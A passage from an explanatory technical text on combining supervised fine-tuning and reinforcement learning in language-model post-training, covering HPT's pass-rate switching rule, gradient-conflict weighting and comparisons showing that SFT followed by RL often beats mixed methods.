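$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight on imitation and can stay constant or follow a schedule. The terms can also be a reward and a teacher's predictions. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, let a 4-billion-parameter agent ask a stronger model for advice in ordinary language while it worked. One term rewarded success at the task. The other trained the agent, working without advice, to match its own predictions when its prompt also contained a successful attempt that had used advice.

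With the reward alone, the agent scored 62.4% when it could ask for advice and 47.5% when it couldn't. Adding distillation changed these scores to 61.4% and 59.8%. Distillation taught the agent to manage without the advice that the reward had taught it to use. However, an agent trained by reward with no adviser scored 54.2%, so the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 5.6 points, less than half the 12.3 points gained by adding distillation.

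Simultaneous training has a drawback too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update in parallel at every step. The model did well on pass@k and kept its general skills, which fell by 5 to 8 points under every other recipe that included SFT. But its pass@1 was lower than after SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

The remaining option is to choose the interface based on a measurement taken during training. The most common measure is success rate, because reinforcement learning has to compute it anyway.

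### A switching rule at three pass rates

Hybrid post-training (HPT), from Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, makes this choice separately for each prompt. The model writes eight answers, and a verifier finds the share $P$ that are correct. The weights on the two losses are then

$$(\alpha,\beta) = \begin{cases} (0,1) & \text{if } P \le \gamma \\ (1,0) & \text{if } P > \gamma \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

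The threshold $\gamma$ was 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama, which was much weaker at mathematics. The rule works as follows for the school problem.

| Correct answers out of eight | Update with $\gamma = 0$ | Update with $\gamma = 2/8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Imitate the reference solution | Imitate the reference solution |
| 1 | Reinforcement learning: +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for each failure | Imitate the reference solution |
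| 7 | Reinforcement learning: +0.38 for each success, −2.65 for the failure | The same as with $\gamma = 0$ |

If none of the eight attempts succeeds, GRPO would have no signal, so the rule discards them and trains on a reference solution that contains 324. If one succeeds, the Qwen version stops using the reference and reinforces the model's own correct solution, even if that solution reached 148 by luck. If seven succeed, the single failed attempt receives most of the correction.

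Although the switch is abrupt for a single group of answers, the probability of imitation falls gradually as the model's success rate on a prompt rises. With $\gamma = 0$, a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$ goes to imitation with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 92% at a success rate of 1% but only 17% at 20%. With the Llama threshold, the probability at a 20% success rate would still be about 80%.

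Imitation dominated early in training, then fell to a small share of the updates. The weaker of two Qwen models was trained mainly by imitation for longer. Raising $\gamma$ to increase imitation did not help: a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% on six maths benchmarks with $\gamma = 0$, 38.7% with 1/8 and 39.0% with 2/8. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7% with HPT and 46.5% with SFT followed by GRPO.

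### When the two gradients disagree

Lv and colleagues argue that imitation and reinforcement learning don't conflict, because both follow from one objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from. The gradient is the sum of a policy gradient and an SFT gradient, so a developer can train on both together, but the two terms can point in opposite directions.

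Suppose a model chooses its own method on 90% of attempts and the demonstrator's method on 10%. When the model uses them, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. With plain rewards, the average policy gradient on the raw score (logit) of the model's own method is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.8-0.4) = 0.036$, towards that method. The SFT gradient on the same score is 0.9 in the opposite direction, 25 times as large. If the two gradients were weighted equally, imitation would push the model away from the method that works better for it. That might be right if the demonstrator's method would become the better one with practice, but neither gradient contains this information.

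Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, choose the weight on imitation from the noise in the two gradients. Let $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ be the variances of the SFT and reinforcement learning gradients, $\Delta^2$ the squared distance between their true values, and $\alpha$ the weight the developer would want if there were no noise. The expected squared error of the combined gradient is

$$(\mu-\alpha)^2\Delta^2 + \mu^2\sigma_s^2 + (1-\mu)^2\sigma_r^2$$

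and the weight that minimises it is

$$\mu^* = \frac{\alpha\,\Delta^2+\sigma_r^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and the other three quantities equal to 1, the weight on imitation is 0.43. If the reinforcement learning gradient becomes noisier and its variance rises to 4, the weight rises to 0.72. But if the gradients differ greatly, with $\Delta^2 = 100$ and both variances back at 1, the weight is 0.30, almost exactly the $\alpha$ the developer chose. The formula therefore adjusts the weight for noise, but the developer still has to decide how to balance gradients that conflict.

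Measuring these quantities at every step would take a lot of compute, so Hu and colleagues estimate them from numbers that training already produces. Their full method, which also reweights the SFT tokens, reached 67.2% on the AMC maths competition, compared with 63.4% for HPT on the same number of tokens. Adaptive weights don't always help. In *LAPO* (2026), which mixes the predictions of the model in training with those of an SFT model, fixed and adaptive mixing scored almost the same on MATH.

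### Do adaptive methods beat a good fixed schedule?

Much of the early evidence for mixed methods came from comparisons with a faulty baseline. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software, which split a batch into parts when it was too large to process at once. One bug let only the first part's gradient reach the optimiser. The other weighted the parts wrongly when their lengths differed. Together they lowered SFT scores by up to 5.7 points. The mixed methods ran on different software that the main bug didn't affect.

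The table gives averages on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LUFFY adds demonstrations to each group of sampled answers, and ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on problems the model fails to solve.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3% |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8% |
| HPT, published score | 52.7% |
| SFT alone, corrected | 52.2% |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6% |
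| Corrected SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0% |

Corrected SFT alone nearly matched HPT. The 50-step sequence also took about 45% less computation than LUFFY and 59% less than ReLIFT. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full sequence averaged 43.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for HPT, the best published mixed result. Llama could solve very few of the problems at the start, so the mixed methods spent much of their training on attempts that earned no reward. After SFT, about 60% of attempts succeeded when reinforcement learning began.

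This is strong evidence against the original claims for mixed methods, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from adaptive switching. Limozin and colleagues didn't rerun HPT or measure its computation, and they couldn't confirm that the bugs had affected its SFT baseline. On three tests outside mathematics, another mixed method, SRFT, had a published average of 62.5%, compared with 59.9% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A mixed stage after properly trained SFT might also help, but none of the published methods had tried it. Hu and colleagues matched token budgets across many mixed methods, but they don't list SFT followed by reinforcement learning among their baselines. A fair test would give a tuned sequence and a tuned adaptive method the same examples and computation.

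There is better evidence for adapting other choices during training. *LLMZero* (2026) used language-model agents to adjust reinforcement learning settings during training while keeping the interface the same, and this beat fixed settings on all four tasks at comparable computation. Switching interfaces can even be harmful when demonstrations are very scarce. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) found that, with 128 demonstrations, restricting HPT to SFT worked better than combining SFT with reinforcement learning.

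### A success rate is not a diagnosis

HPT takes into account how often the model fails, but not why. If the model fails the school problem eight times, it may never try adding the pens and pencils, or it may solve the problem only once in 30 attempts. It may also make one small slip in a different place each time, or write the right answer in a form the verifier rejects. In all of these cases, HPT trains the model to imitate the reference solution.

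That will often help a little, because a good solution contains the missing idea, the right sum and the expected format. But it may still be the wrong remedy. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in 64, so more sampling would let it learn from its own solutions, with less risk to its other skills. A high success rate can also be misleading. A model that gets seven out of eight answers right may have lost every method but one, and the rule would keep reinforcing that method.

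Choosing an interface by bottleneck would require the tests described earlier, such as pass@k at large $k$ and success from a correct prefix. Running them on every prompt at every step would take far too much compute. Testing 200 prompts with 256 attempts each takes 51,200 attempts, enough for HPT to make 6,400 of its decisions. A developer could run the tests between stages, though, and use the results to choose the next interface for a whole group of prompts. Liang and colleagues come close to this in their final stage. They measure how much of each specialist's gain the student has recovered and how far its predictions overlap with each specialist's, and use both to decide which specialists should keep teaching. However, they are still choosing between teachers that all provide the same kind of signal.
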